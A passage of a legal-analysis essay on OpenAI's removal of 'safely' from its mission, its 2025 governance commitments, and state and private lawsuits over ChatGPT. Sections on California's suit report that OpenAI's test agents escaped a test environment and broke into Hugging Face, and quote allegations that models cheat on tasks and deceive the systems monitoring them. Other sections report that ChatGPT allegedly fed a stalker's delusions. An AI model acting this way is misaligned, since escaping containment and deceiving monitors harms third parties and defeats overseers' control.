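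The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require OpenAI to reduce a model's risks, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may not sit on OpenAI Group's board, though he can attend its meetings. OpenAI also promised to keep taking measures "to mitigate risks to teens and others", to report publicly on its progress at least once a year, and to meet regularly with the California attorney general's office.

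Everything in the first rule depends on what "the mission" means, and the documents do not all describe it in the same way.

| Document | The mission | Safety wording |
|---|---|---|
| The nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, as quoted in Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* | "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity" | None in the words quoted |
| California's memorandum | The mission in the nonprofit's certificate, which OpenAI Group must share | None in the mission, but separate safety terms |
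| Delaware's announcement | Ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, "including through the safe development and distribution of such technology" | Part of the mission |
| OpenAI's Charter | Ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity" | The next sentence promises to attempt "safe and beneficial AGI" |

Jennings's version is the most useful for arguing that safety belongs to the mission, but it comes from a press release. The Charter also has limited legal force. California's memorandum requires OpenAI Group to publish the Charter as the principles it will use to carry out the mission, but Not For Private Gain notes that a promise in the Charter would bind the company only if its certificate of incorporation included that promise.

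### Is it hard to hold the boards to account?

Ebrahim listed the main safety terms in his article but still thought the boards would be hard to hold accountable without mention of safety in their missions. He added that Bonta had not indicated whether he knew that "safely" had been deleted.

Bonta could hardly have known about the altered tax return at the time of the memorandum, because Altman signed it three weeks later. OpenAI also did not have to tell him, because its duty to give 21 days' notice covers changes to the mission in OpenAI Group's certificate of incorporation, not in a tax return. For the same reason, removing "safely" from the return did not alter the mission that the attorneys general can enforce.

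The safety terms also counter much of Ebrahim's argument about wording. The committee can stop a release whether or not the mission contains the word "safely", and the directors must set profit aside whenever a decision concerns safety. If OpenAI breaks these terms, California's attorney general can take the dispute to San Francisco Superior Court.

Both attorneys general had also treated safety as part of the mission. In September 2025, after reports of young people's deaths, they wrote to OpenAI's board that making sure AI is deployed safely "is mandated by OpenAI's charitable mission", according to MLex's *OpenAI warned over safety by California, Delaware AGs* (2025). That position would make it hard for them to cite a tax form now as a reason to read the mission more narrowly.

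But the rule about considering only the mission limits which interests directors may consider without setting how much risk they may accept. A director who sincerely believed that releasing a model quickly would benefit humanity could vote to release it, and an attorney general who disagreed would have to argue about what benefits humanity. The word "safely" in the certificate would have given the attorney general a stronger argument, so Ebrahim has a point, though a court would still have to decide how safe a model must be.

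His concern about who sits on the boards is more serious. When he wrote, every director of the Foundation except Kolter also sat on the board of OpenAI Group, so the directors were largely supervising themselves. OpenAI agreed that within a year a second director would serve only on the Foundation's board.

Not For Private Gain (2026) reviewed OpenAI's compliance in September. Its authors are advocates, but they gave OpenAI credit for several of the terms.

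| Term | Their assessment in September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Directors consider only the mission on safety | "Potentially noncompliant" |
| Committee can halt releases | "Compliant" |
| Second director on the Foundation's board only | Not yet named; due in late October |
| Measures to reduce risks to teenagers and others | "Partially compliant" |
| Annual public report | Not yet published; first one due soon |

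The best evidence that the committee does its job comes from the Musk trial. Kolter testified that it had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed and had caused other delays by requesting more information. He said nobody had resisted. It is unclear which models these were or what worried the committee, so the testimony shows that the committee uses its power but not how well it does so.

Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, gave less reassuring testimony. He called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and said the business was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He was answering a question about research staff, so he may not have been describing the nonprofit's legal duties. But Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff to help the committee, whose members all serve part-time.

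The group based its doubts about the first term mainly on events in July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. (California sued OpenAI over the attack in November.) On 27 June, OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". The term forbids directors from making poor safety decisions for profit. The attack is evidence of poor safety decisions, but not of that motive. It is also unclear whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier warnings.

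Ebrahim is therefore right that accountability will be difficult, but the removal of "safely" is a small part of the reason. OpenAI has not explained which decisions it counts as "safety and security issues", and the contract that gives the committee its approval rights is not public. The attorneys general can ask for such information, but outsiders mostly have to wait for OpenAI to publish it or for it to come out in a trial like Musk's.

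### Why the October terms do not help an injured user sue

The promise to reduce risks to "teens and others" comes closest to what the Raines and the other families want. But the only parties to California's memorandum are the attorney general and the nonprofit, and its terms "apply only to the Parties". Under the heading "No impact on any other case", both sides reserve their rights in other litigation.

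California sometimes lets an outsider enforce a contract. In *Goonewardene v. ADP* (2019), the state's Supreme Court required the outsider to show that the parties' motivating purpose was to benefit people like them, and that allowing the suit would fit the contract's aims and the parties' reasonable expectations. A bereaved parent could make a fair case on the first requirement, because the attorneys general had written to OpenAI about deaths the month before the memorandum. The second requirement would probably defeat the claim, because Bonta and OpenAI limited the memorandum to themselves and chose a court for disputes between them.

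Timing would also be a problem, because a promise made on 27 October 2025 cannot have governed how OpenAI treated Adam Raine that spring. Of the people whose deaths led to the suits described so far, only Austin Gordon was found dead after that date. He was found six days later, and most of his conversations with ChatGPT came before the promise.

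## Complaints filed after the change became known

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 1 June 2026, more than three months after the first reports that OpenAI had taken "safely" out of its mission statement. In a complaint of about 80 pages, he attacks the company's safety promises but doesn't mention the deletion or the tax return. He relies instead on OpenAI's continued public claim that safety is "core to our mission".

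California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued on 16 November. In the complaint's introduction, he accuses OpenAI of misleading people about its safeguards, also without quoting the mission statement. It is less clear whether and how the private plaintiffs who sued in between have used the new wording.

### How Florida uses the mission

The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) contains ten claims. Four come under the Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, a consumer statute similar to California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL). The others are negligence, gross negligence, strict liability for defective design, strict liability for failure to warn, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026) described the suit as apparently the first of its kind.

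Under the Florida statute, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably, to that consumer's detriment. Uthmeier alleges that OpenAI falsely presented ChatGPT as safe, adequately tested, able to carry out complex tasks and having human characteristics, and that it failed to warn of the dangers. As part of the safety allegation, he accuses OpenAI of "representing a dedication to safety as a core part of OpenAI's mission" while knowing that ChatGPT often gave false or dangerous information.

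The statement comes from a page on OpenAI's website about safety and alignment. The page gives the mission in nearly the same words as the 2024 tax return, then adds that safety "is thus core to our mission". By writing "thus", OpenAI presents safety as following from benefiting humanity, so on its account the shorter mission statement still covers safety. That is a reasonable answer to Ebrahim, but it also gives Florida a current promise to cite against the company.

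Uthmeier repeats the allegation in his fraud claim, next to a line from OpenAI's marketing, "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default". That line is easier to test because it describes the product rather than the company's purpose. Uthmeier seems to agree, since he asks for damages only over the claim that ChatGPT is safe for teenagers. He alleges that OpenAI "has known, or should have known" the truth about that claim, but he will have to prove that OpenAI knew, because carelessness is not enough for fraud in Florida.

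He also uses the mission to argue that a Florida court has jurisdiction over the OpenAI Foundation. Much as the Raines did, he describes the nonprofit as responsible for "establishing the organization's safety mission" and for publishing the Model Spec. A state's courts do not have jurisdiction over a parent organisation merely because its subsidiary does business there. The Model Spec is therefore more useful to his argument than the mission, because it contains rules for the product that Floridians were using.

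### What Florida left out

Uthmeier quotes OpenAI's 2015 promise to work "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" and writes that it lasted until March 2019, when OpenAI created its capped-profit company. But OpenAI kept that phrase in its tax returns for years afterwards, including the one Altman signed in November 2024. If the promise was already empty in 2019, Uthmeier could have cited those returns as good examples of OpenAI repeating it. Uthmeier also describes the October 2025 restructuring but not the return Altman signed three weeks later, which dropped both the phrase and "safely".

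He may have left the returns out on purpose, since a consumer might look at OpenAI's website before subscribing but probably wouldn't read its Form 990. He also had insiders' accounts that were more informative about how OpenAI set its priorities, most of them from an April 2026 article in The New Yorker by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz.

According to that article, Jan Leike told the board by email that OpenAI was "going off the rails on its mission" and ranked safety third, after revenue and research into more capable models. OpenAI had promised his superalignment team 20% of its computing power, but Uthmeier alleges that the team got 1% to 2%. He also alleges that Altman assured the board in December 2022 that a safety panel had approved many features of GPT-4, and that the board then learned the panel had not approved some of them.

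These accounts would be much better evidence than the deletion of "safely" if witnesses confirm them. For now, most are press reports, and Leike's team worked on future systems. Altman made a more relevant remark on stage at the TED conference in April 2025, on the day Adam Raine died. He said that OpenAI learns to build safe systems by deploying them "while the stakes are relatively low". The families behind the Lacey and Enneking suits also complain about this strategy, and Altman's remark gives Florida a description of it in his own words.

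### Strengths and weaknesses of Florida's claims

Much of Florida's evidence comes from suits already pending in California, including those over Adam Raine, Zane Shamblin, Suzanne Adams and Allan Brooks, none of whom lived in Florida. The state's own cases include the death of Joshua Enneking, the 2025 shooting at Florida State University and the killing of two University of South Florida graduate students in 2026, which Uthmeier says the killer planned with ChatGPT's help.

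Uthmeier also blames ChatGPT for addiction and cognitive decline among young people. The research he cites for this is weaker evidence than the transcripts. One four-week study from the MIT Media Lab found that people who spent more time on ChatGPT each day were lonelier and more dependent on it, but lonely people may use it more. Uthmeier includes cognitive decline among the design defects, and OpenAI will probably attack this claim first.

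A more basic problem is that his account of parental controls contradicts itself. He writes that OpenAI has no ability to tell parents what their children discuss with ChatGPT, but two paragraphs later he acknowledges that parents who link their account to a child's can receive alerts in "limited situations". The second version is still a fair criticism, since the controls are optional and show parents little, but OpenAI will quote the first.

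Uthmeier also has to address whether ChatGPT is a product. He asserts that it is for strict liability, but elsewhere he writes that chatbots like ChatGPT "provide an online service". One of his consumer claims depends on that description because it relies on the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, a federal law that requires operators of online services to get parents' consent before collecting personal information from children under 13. The two positions can be reconciled, because a privacy statute may use "service" more broadly than product liability law does. But OpenAI calls ChatGPT a service in California, and Florida's wording will be useful to it. The other consumer claims don't depend on the answer, because Florida's statute covers both goods and services.

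For a service not aimed at children, the federal law behind the privacy claim applies only when the operator has "actual knowledge" that it is collecting information from a child. Uthmeier alleges that tens of thousands of children under 13 use ChatGPT in Florida and that they can get an account by entering a false date of birth. These allegations suggest that OpenAI knows it has young users, but they may not show that it knew any particular child's age, unless the child mentioned it in a conversation.

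The state wants civil penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation. Under the statute, a violation is wilful if the company should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. The state also seeks damages, including punitive damages, and a declaration that OpenAI's marketing and distribution of ChatGPT in Florida are a public nuisance. It asks for a court order that would require verifiable parental consent for children under 13 and bar OpenAI from misrepresenting ChatGPT's risks or failing to warn of them.

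OpenAI's public response dealt mainly with the shootings. Action News Jax reported that the company said its models had repeatedly encouraged the suspects to seek real-world support, including from mental health professionals, and that the company had cooperated with the police. OpenAI also called ChatGPT "a general-purpose tool" that hundreds of millions of people use for legitimate purposes. That widespread use could help OpenAI against the design claims, where a court weighs benefits against risks, but it does not address the charge that OpenAI's statements about safety were false.

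### California's suit over OpenAI's testing

California Attorney General Rob Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* concerns how OpenAI tests its models rather than what ChatGPT tells its users. It follows the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by AI agents that OpenAI was testing. Bonta names the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC as defendants, but not Sam Altman.

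Bonta alleges that OpenAI repeatedly assured the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments they could not escape. He writes that OpenAI instead broke its own internal policies and continued experiments despite evidence that its safeguards were inadequate. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, quotes his description of "dangerous models that fail to follow instructions, cheat on tasks" and deceive the systems monitoring them.

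These assurances are a better basis for a deception claim than a mission statement. A court can check a promise of constant monitoring against OpenAI's logs and policies, but it would have to decide for itself what counts as benefiting humanity.

Bonta also accuses OpenAI of concealing the scale of the problem. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports his allegation that the company told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but disclosed only 27 to the public. Some of the undisclosed incidents may have been trivial, and their details would show whether OpenAI had a good reason to omit them. Bonta says OpenAI has refused to provide those details and has answered his subpoenas mostly with blog posts and other public material.

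OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the suit appeared to single out the company for a challenge that every major AI laboratory had identified. This point may help OpenAI argue that its precautions were reasonable by industry standards, but it is no defence to deception, because a rival's failure does not make OpenAI's own assurances true. Pusateri also described OpenAI's response to the break-in as "extensive and transparent" and said that it had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. To support the claim of transparency, the company will have to explain the gap between 27 incidents and 80.

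| | Florida | California |
|---|---|---|
| Filed | 1 June 2026, Highlands County | 16 November 2026, San Francisco |
| Subject | ChatGPT's effect on users and the public | Testing of experimental AI agents |
| Statutes | Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act; public nuisance | Unfair Competition Law; public nuisance |
| Statements called misleading | Safety is core to the mission; ChatGPT keeps teenagers safe; testing is adequate | OpenAI monitors its models closely and tests them in secure environments |
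| Penalty per violation | Up to $10,000 | $2,500 from each defendant |
| Other remedies | Damages, parental consent for under-13s, warnings | Repayment, surrender of profits, an end to the practices |

California's penalties could be negligible or very large, depending on what the court counts as a violation. Counting each of 80 incidents once against both defendants would produce $400,000. But in *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a case about misleading marketing of pelvic implants, the California Court of Appeal upheld about $302 million in penalties under the UCL and a related advertising statute, counting each misleading communication separately. Under that approach, the penalties would depend far more on how many times OpenAI repeated its safety assurances than on the number of incidents.

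Both states also allege public nuisance, which is conduct that harms a whole community. Companies usually object that nuisance law was never meant for products they no longer control once customers have them. The Oklahoma Supreme Court accepted this argument in 2021 when it threw out a judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids. California courts have been more favorable to government plaintiffs. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), the state's Court of Appeal held paint companies liable for promoting lead paint for use in homes when they knew it was dangerous. Bonta may not need to extend the law that far, because he complains of a danger from OpenAI's own experiments. Florida's nuisance claim is more vulnerable to the companies' objection because it concerns a product already in users' hands.

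### Why the October 2025 memorandum is not the basis of the suit

California Attorney General Bonta said in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that the concessions he had won from OpenAI would ensure that "safety will be prioritized". Just over a year later, he accused the company of a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability".

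Yet he sues under the UCL and the nuisance provisions of the Civil Code, not for breach of the memorandum that contains those concessions. His introduction does not mention the memorandum or its rule that directors may consider only the mission on safety issues.

He has practical reasons for this choice. OpenAI Group, which runs the business, is not a party to the memorandum, but he can sue the company under the UCL and ask for penalties and profits. In a deception claim, he also doesn't have to argue about what the mission requires. He only has to show that OpenAI's statements were likely to mislead people. He can still use the memorandum later as evidence of what OpenAI had promised, and both sides reserved their rights in other cases when they signed it.

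The suit is of limited use to the families, because a ruling that OpenAI misdescribed its test environments would reveal little about whether GPT-4o was safe for Adam Raine. Bonta's wider allegation about OpenAI's culture would help them more if he obtains internal documents to support it, particularly any that date back to the release of GPT-4o.

### The private suits since February

The plaintiff in *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026) was the private plaintiff most likely to use the deletion. She sued in San Francisco in April, two months after reports of the deletion, and her lawyers at Edelson PC had written the chapter on OpenAI's abandoned "safety mission" in the Raines' complaint. It is unclear whether they mentioned the new wording in Doe's.

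Doe alleges that ChatGPT fed the delusions of a man who was stalking her. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* reports that he was facing four felony counts over bomb threats and an assault with a deadly weapon, and was due to be released. Her claims are negligence, design defect, failure to warn and violation of the UCL, none of which depends on OpenAI's mission.

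Like Suzanne Adams's estate, Doe is suing over another person's conversations with ChatGPT. She says the man's paranoia will grow once he has access to ChatGPT again, so in addition to punitive damages she wants an order barring OpenAI from providing therapy through ChatGPT and from generating "diagnostic-style psychological analyses" of particular people. The ban on such analyses is narrow enough to be workable, and it resembles the safeguard that might have stopped ChatGPT from telling Stein-Erik Soelberg that he was mentally healthy.

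The Florida State University shooting has led to several private suits. In *Joshi v. OpenAI Foundation*, filed in federal court in Florida on 10 May, the widow of one of the two men killed alleges that the gunman asked ChatGPT how many victims would attract national attention and when the student union was busiest. Two other suits, *Mall* and *Askins*, concern the same attack. It is unclear whether the judge has ruled on OpenAI's argument that it had no duty to warn, or on the First Amendment dispute.

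The questions quoted in Joshi are more alarming than anything in Soelberg's published chats, which helps the widow show that violence was foreseeable. But OpenAI can answer that each question could have come from a student, a journalist or a novelist. Her case will be stronger if she can show the questions came close together, because a system that checks whole conversations could then have detected the pattern. Florida's complaint also describes a suit by the parents of Sam Nelson, a Texas teenager who died in 2025 after ChatGPT allegedly told him that two substances were safe to take together. His death was not a suicide, so OpenAI could not cite referrals to crisis lines in its defence.

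Michael Lines sued in San Francisco in June, represented by the Tech Justice Law Project. The *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) repeats the usual product liability and UCL claims but adds one that the Raines did not make, negligent undertaking. A person who has no duty to help a stranger may still be liable for helping carelessly if this increases the danger or the stranger relies on the help. For example, a passer-by who chooses to direct traffic around an accident must do so with care, even though he had no duty to step in.

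This theory could fit the ChatGPT cases well. OpenAI chose to monitor conversations for self-harm and to train ChatGPT to respond to people in distress, so plaintiffs can argue that it had to do both with reasonable care. Karen Enneking could make the same argument about ChatGPT's alleged promise that someone would come to help her son. The claim would also make OpenAI's specific safety commitments more important because, unlike a general hope of benefiting humanity, they help show what it undertook to do.

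The complaints also differ on a smaller point, OpenAI's corporate structure. Lines treats OpenAI Group PBC as the new name of OpenAI OpCo, the company that the Raines say developed and sold ChatGPT. Doe and Florida sue the two as separate companies, and Florida describes OpCo as a subsidiary of OpenAI Group. Plaintiffs who want to connect the Foundation's mission to the seller of ChatGPT will need to get that structure right.

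It is also unclear whether the deletion appears in the three suits that the Tech Justice Law Project announced on 16 October, or in the eight that state attorneys general announced on 14 October. On 12 November, four nonprofit groups brought a less conventional suit against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX together. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), they argue that the companies are building systems they cannot control.

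The groups begin with the July break-in and similar incidents, then turn to the companies' own warnings, quoting Altman's 2015 prediction that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world". Such warnings are more useful to them than OpenAI's mission because a change in one company's tax return could not support a claim against five. Their first obstacle will be standing, because private plaintiffs, unlike an attorney general, can sue under the UCL only if they have lost money or property. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the California Supreme Court let an organisation meet that test by showing that it had diverted staff time to counter the practice it was challenging, and these groups may make the same argument.

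### Whether the earlier plaintiffs have added the change

The earlier plaintiffs could still cite the deletion by amending their complaints. The Raines and Jacob Irwin had amended theirs before the February reports. The Lanier Law Firm had prepared Irwin's amended complaint by December 2025. The Shamblins amended theirs in 2026 but did not mention the tax return.

It is unclear whether anyone in the San Francisco proceeding has since amended a complaint to add the change in wording. With 33 suits before one judge, amending each complaint separately would be inefficient. Plaintiffs in coordinated cases often file a single master complaint of their shared allegations, and the lawyers whom Judge Schulman approved as leaders in August could include the change there. They would then have to decide which of their claims it supports.

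## What the mission wording could prove, claim by claim

A plaintiff could use the old wording to show that OpenAI's nonprofit, in its tax returns for 2022 and 2023, described its purpose as building AI that "safely benefits humanity". The deletion of "safely" might show that by November 2025 OpenAI's leaders had come to care less about safety. The old wording is usually more useful to a plaintiff because it was in OpenAI's most recent return during most of the conversations behind the suits.

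How much either could prove depends on the claim, since jurors have to decide something different for each one.

### Strict liability

In a design-defect claim, the jury judges the product. *Barker v. Lull Engineering*, the case that set out California's two tests for design defects, separates this from negligence, where the jury judges the manufacturer's conduct. OpenAI's strict liability for GPT-4o's design therefore depends on whether the product was defective, regardless of whether its directors cared about safety.

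A court can still admit evidence about the company if it helps the jury assess the design. In *Kim v. Toyota* (2018), a driver injured in a pickup without electronic stability control sued Toyota, and the trial judge let the company show that its competitors did not include the system as standard either. The California Supreme Court held that jurors may hear such evidence to weigh a design's risks and benefits, but not to show that the manufacturer behaved reasonably.

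The mission would probably fail that test, because "safely benefits humanity" doesn't show whether OpenAI could have made ChatGPT refuse questions about suicide methods, or what the change would have cost. The Raines have much better evidence on both points. GPT-4o's score of 73.5% in longer test conversations suggests how often it failed, and OpenAI's 2022 rule on refusing self-harm requests suggests that a refusal was feasible.

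The mission wording could be slightly more relevant under the consumer-expectations test, because a seller's public statements can influence what ordinary users expect. The Raines argue that a reasonable consumer would not expect a product's safety features to "degrade" during normal use. But users form their expectations from advertisements, product pages and experience, and hardly ever from the tax return of OpenAI's charity.

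To prove failure to warn, the plaintiffs must show that OpenAI knew or could have known of the danger. A promise to build AI safely implies that AI can be unsafe, but that is far too general to prove the claim. The jury needs evidence about a particular danger, such as safeguards that weaken in long conversations.

Even evidence much closer to the product can fail to prove this claim. In the Raines' amended complaint, Edelson PC quotes Altman as admitting that teenagers use ChatGPT "as a therapist, a life coach" and that "we haven't figured that out yet". Altman made the remark on a podcast in July 2025, three months after Adam's death, and he was referring to whether such conversations should have the same legal confidentiality as those with a therapist. The remark shows that by that summer he knew how teenagers used ChatGPT, but it doesn't show what he knew in the spring.

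Tyson & Mendes, a law firm that analysed the Raines' claims, expects OpenAI to argue that ChatGPT is not a product. If a court agreed, the company's priorities would matter more.

### Negligence and a company's own standards

In a negligence claim, a company's own safety rules can help jurors decide what reasonable care required. In *Dillenbeck v. City of Los Angeles* (1968), which arose from a collision with a police car on an emergency call, the California Supreme Court held that the jury should have heard the police department's rules on emergency driving. It reasoned that an organisation that writes a safety rule has probably judged the precaution to be practical and compatible with its work. Jurors could still decide that ordinary care required more or less than the rule did.

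But a company's own standards do not set the legal standard. Under California's standard jury instruction on custom, CACI No. 413, jurors may consider customs and practices, but these do not necessarily determine what a reasonable person would have done. This protects companies that hold themselves to a stricter rule than the law does, which would otherwise have a reason to write no safety rules.

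An internal standard also cannot create a legal duty. In *Minch v. California Highway Patrol* (2006), a passing car hit a tow-truck driver at the scene of an accident, and he sued the officers there for failing to protect him. The Court of Appeal held that the patrol's safety manual did not give them a duty to do so. First County Bank would face the same objection if it argued that a mission to benefit "humanity" gave OpenAI a duty to protect Suzanne Adams.

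*Dillenbeck* also applies best to a standard that people can clearly follow or break, such as OpenAI's Model Spec. According to Edelson PC, Altman told Tucker Carlson that the Spec lets the public see "how we intend for the model to behave". The Spec forbade ChatGPT to enable self-harm, so jurors can compare that rule with the transcript and decide whether ChatGPT broke it. They can't do the same with "safely benefits humanity", which specifies no action for an engineer to take.

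The Raines argue that the later versions of the Model Spec were dangerous, but if they hold OpenAI to those versions, they seem to accept them as reasonable. *Dillenbeck* lets them instead present the 2022 rule as the standard, arguing that OpenAI had once judged it practical to refuse requests for self-harm content, and treat the later versions as a departure from it. OpenAI would answer that it learned from experience that flat refusals could hurt people in distress. That is a serious argument about what careful companies do, and the mission statement would add nothing to it.

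The deletion is even weaker evidence of negligence, because changing the wording of a tax return was not careless treatment of any user and injured no one.

### Deception and puffery

Puffery is praise too vague for a reasonable buyer to rely on, such as "the best coffee in town". A café isn't liable for saying this, even if its coffee is bad. Whether a safety statement is puffery depends mainly on how specific it is, and judges have ruled differently on very similar wording.

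The leading California case favours injured users. Fred Hauter, a teenager, was practising with a "Golfing Gizmo", a golf ball attached to a cord, when the ball hit his head and damaged his brain. The carton was labelled "Completely Safe Ball Will Not Hit Player". In *Hauter v. Zogarts* (Tobriner, 1975), the California Supreme Court held that this was a statement of fact about the product. The sellers argued that they had meant it to cover only well-hit shots, but the court considered their intention irrelevant and relied on what a customer would reasonably believe. It upheld the trial judge's decision to set aside a unanimous jury verdict for the sellers.

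The word "safely" alone was not enough in *Azoulai v. BMW of North America LLC*, where Freeman (2017) dismissed a consumer fraud suit by drivers who said that BMW's self-closing doors had crushed their fingers or those of relatives. She found nothing "specific and measurable" in the promise that the doors would close "safely". The drivers had chosen not to sue for their injuries, although it seemed to Freeman that they could have brought a product liability claim.

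In another case, though, a judge refused to dismiss a claim over the words "safe" and "safely" as puffery. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit describes the suit, which was brought under California law by a man who said that a PetSafe collar had burned holes in his dog's neck. The company had advertised its products as "safe", and the packaging of one promised that it "safely keeps pets away from flowerbeds". A customer can check whether a collar hurts a dog, so the word is more likely to count as a promise when it describes what a particular product does.

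Statements about a company's commitment to safety are closer to a mission statement. Judge Jon Tigar of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California considered such statements in a 2015 *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss*, after taxi companies sued Uber over its advertising. Uber argued that phrases such as "we are committed to" made its statements only aspirations, but Tigar refused to give such phrases automatic protection. He accepted that readers might dismiss a claim about Uber's commitment as puffery, because nobody can measure commitment, but thought they could take "best in class safety" as a fact.

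In *XYZ Two Way Radio Service v. Uber Technologies, Inc.* (2016), a federal judge in New York found that much the same statements by Uber were generally puffery. A judge in San Diego later sided with Tigar, according to MediaPost's *Uber Can't Shake False Advertising Claims*.

Two New York rulings from spring 2026 on recalled child car seats, both described on the law professor Rebecca Tushnet's blog, show how small differences in wording can separate a verifiable safety claim from puffery. *safety claims aren’t vague in context of child car seats* (2026) covers a manufacturer that had advertised that its seats exceeded American safety standards and that independent laboratories regularly tested its products. The judge held that parents could take these claims as verifiable facts. *“higher standard of safety” is puffery even as to child car seats* (2026) reports that, less than three weeks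 later, another judge dismissed a suit over a seat advertised as meeting a "higher standard of safety" and coming from Germany. The reference to testing seems to be much of the reason the rulings differed.

"Safely benefits humanity" is probably puffery by these standards. It describes what OpenAI hoped to achieve rather than what ChatGPT does, and no test could establish whether general-purpose AI had done this. Florida relies on OpenAI's marketing line "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default", which is a much better basis for a claim.

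One way plaintiffs can strengthen the mission wording is to treat it as part of a campaign. In a case Tigar cited, over cars that accelerated without warning, a federal judge held that Toyota had gone beyond puffery by presenting itself as a company "obsessing over" safety. OpenAI has also made safety part of its public image, so a plaintiff could combine the mission with its website and product announcements.

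The other is to show that OpenAI knew its words were misleading. In 2024 a federal judge let claims over Meta's general statements about safety go ahead because Meta allegedly knew Instagram was harming its users. But the knowledge has to concern the subject of the statement. *Pretrial Order No. 28* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, dismissed claims by passengers who said Uber drivers had sexually assaulted them after Uber advertised "Stay safe tonight. Use Uber." Judge Charles Breyer read the advertisement as a promise only that a ride was safer than driving drunk, so whatever Uber knew about assaults did not make the advertisement deceptive. OpenAI could similarly argue that its mission concerned AI's effect on the world, not ChatGPT's replies to one distressed user.

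A 2021 San Francisco ruling should also worry the plaintiffs. Four women who alleged assault or harassment by Uber drivers argued that the company put growth above everything else and that its public statements about safety were false. The judge dropped their fraud allegations and indicated that their claims for punitive damages might fail too, according to Bloomberg Law's *Uber Gets Sexual Assault Liability Suits Trimmed in California* (2021). The ChatGPT plaintiffs make a similar argument about growth and safety, but mostly to support product claims rather than fraud claims.

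### Whether anyone read the tax return

A private plaintiff who bases a claim under California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) on a false statement must have relied on it. The California Supreme Court established this in the *Tobacco II Cases* (2009), which said the statement must be an immediate cause of what the plaintiff did. Tigar dismissed the taxi companies' UCL claim because they had not believed Uber's advertisements themselves, and he held that their customers' reliance was not enough.

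Fred Hauter had read the carton, but the Raines do not allege that Adam read OpenAI's tax return, and a 16-year-old looking for help with geometry is unlikely to have done so. *Tobacco II* relaxes the rule for long advertising campaigns, since a smoker who saw cigarette advertisements for decades can't be expected to name the one that persuaded him. But the plaintiff must still have seen the campaign, and OpenAI's Form 990 is a filing for the IRS and people who monitor charities, not an advertisement.

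The Raines can avoid the problem because most of their UCL claim rests on violations of other laws rather than on a false statement. For the marketing part, they would do better to rely on OpenAI's descriptions of ChatGPT's safeguards, which a user or parent might have seen.

The plaintiffs can also argue that OpenAI concealed a danger. That claim is strongest when it concerns something that only the company knew, such as the results of its internal tests. In the first of the car-seat cases, the judge rejected the claim that the manufacturer had hidden a defect, because parents had already complained about it on Reddit and to the federal road-safety agency. New York law governed that case, but the lesson is useful in California too.

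### Punitive damages

The mission wording is most likely to help the plaintiffs on punitive damages, because here the jury does consider what the company's leaders were thinking. Under California *Civil Code section 3294*, a plaintiff must prove malice, oppression or fraud. Malice includes "despicable conduct" carried out with a "willful and conscious disregard of the rights or safety of others". The Raines say OpenAI acted this way towards vulnerable children.

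A company can be made to pay punitive damages only if an officer, director or managing agent committed the malicious act, authorised it or approved it afterwards. In *White v. Ultramar* (1999), the California Supreme Court defined a managing agent as someone with real authority over company policy, which excludes most supervisors. Justia's *CACI No. 3947. Punitive Damages*, California's standard jury instruction, requires clear and convincing evidence of both the malice and the involvement of an officer, director or managing agent. The notes to a companion instruction, Justia's *CACI No. 3946. Punitive Damages*, cite a case that applies the same standard to proof that the company approved an employee's conduct.

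The tax return easily satisfies the requirement about who acted, because Altman, the chief executive, signed it. It is harder to prove conscious disregard from his signature. Conscious disregard means that a person knew of the probable danger and deliberately failed to avoid it. A leader could shorten a mission statement without knowing of any danger to users, or know of one and leave the statement unchanged.

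*Grimshaw v. Ford* (1981) is an example of stronger proof. A teenager suffered severe burns when another car hit a Ford Pinto from behind and the Pinto's fuel tank leaked. Ford's crash tests had revealed the weakness, its engineers had identified inexpensive fixes, and senior managers had approved the car anyway. The Court of Appeal upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages on this evidence, with no need to consult Ford's statements of corporate purpose.

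The Raines make similar allegations. They say Altman overruled staff who wanted more time for testing. They also allege that, after the May 2024 change to the Model Spec, OpenAI's internal reports showed a sharp rise in conversations involving mental-health crises, self-harm and psychosis. If those reports exist and reached Altman while Adam was alive, they could help prove that OpenAI knew of the danger, as the crash tests did against Ford in *Grimshaw*. But the Raines make the allegation about the reports "on information and belief", which usually means that the lawyers do not yet have the documents.

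The 73.5% test score comes from a document that OpenAI published four months after Adam died. It is good evidence that GPT-4o had a weakness, but for punitive damages the Raines must also show that someone senior knew about it in time to act.

Alongside such evidence, the mission wording could at most help show a motive. The old wording might even help OpenAI, whose lawyers could cite it as a sign that its leaders took safety seriously when they released GPT-4o.

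### Getting the wording before a jury

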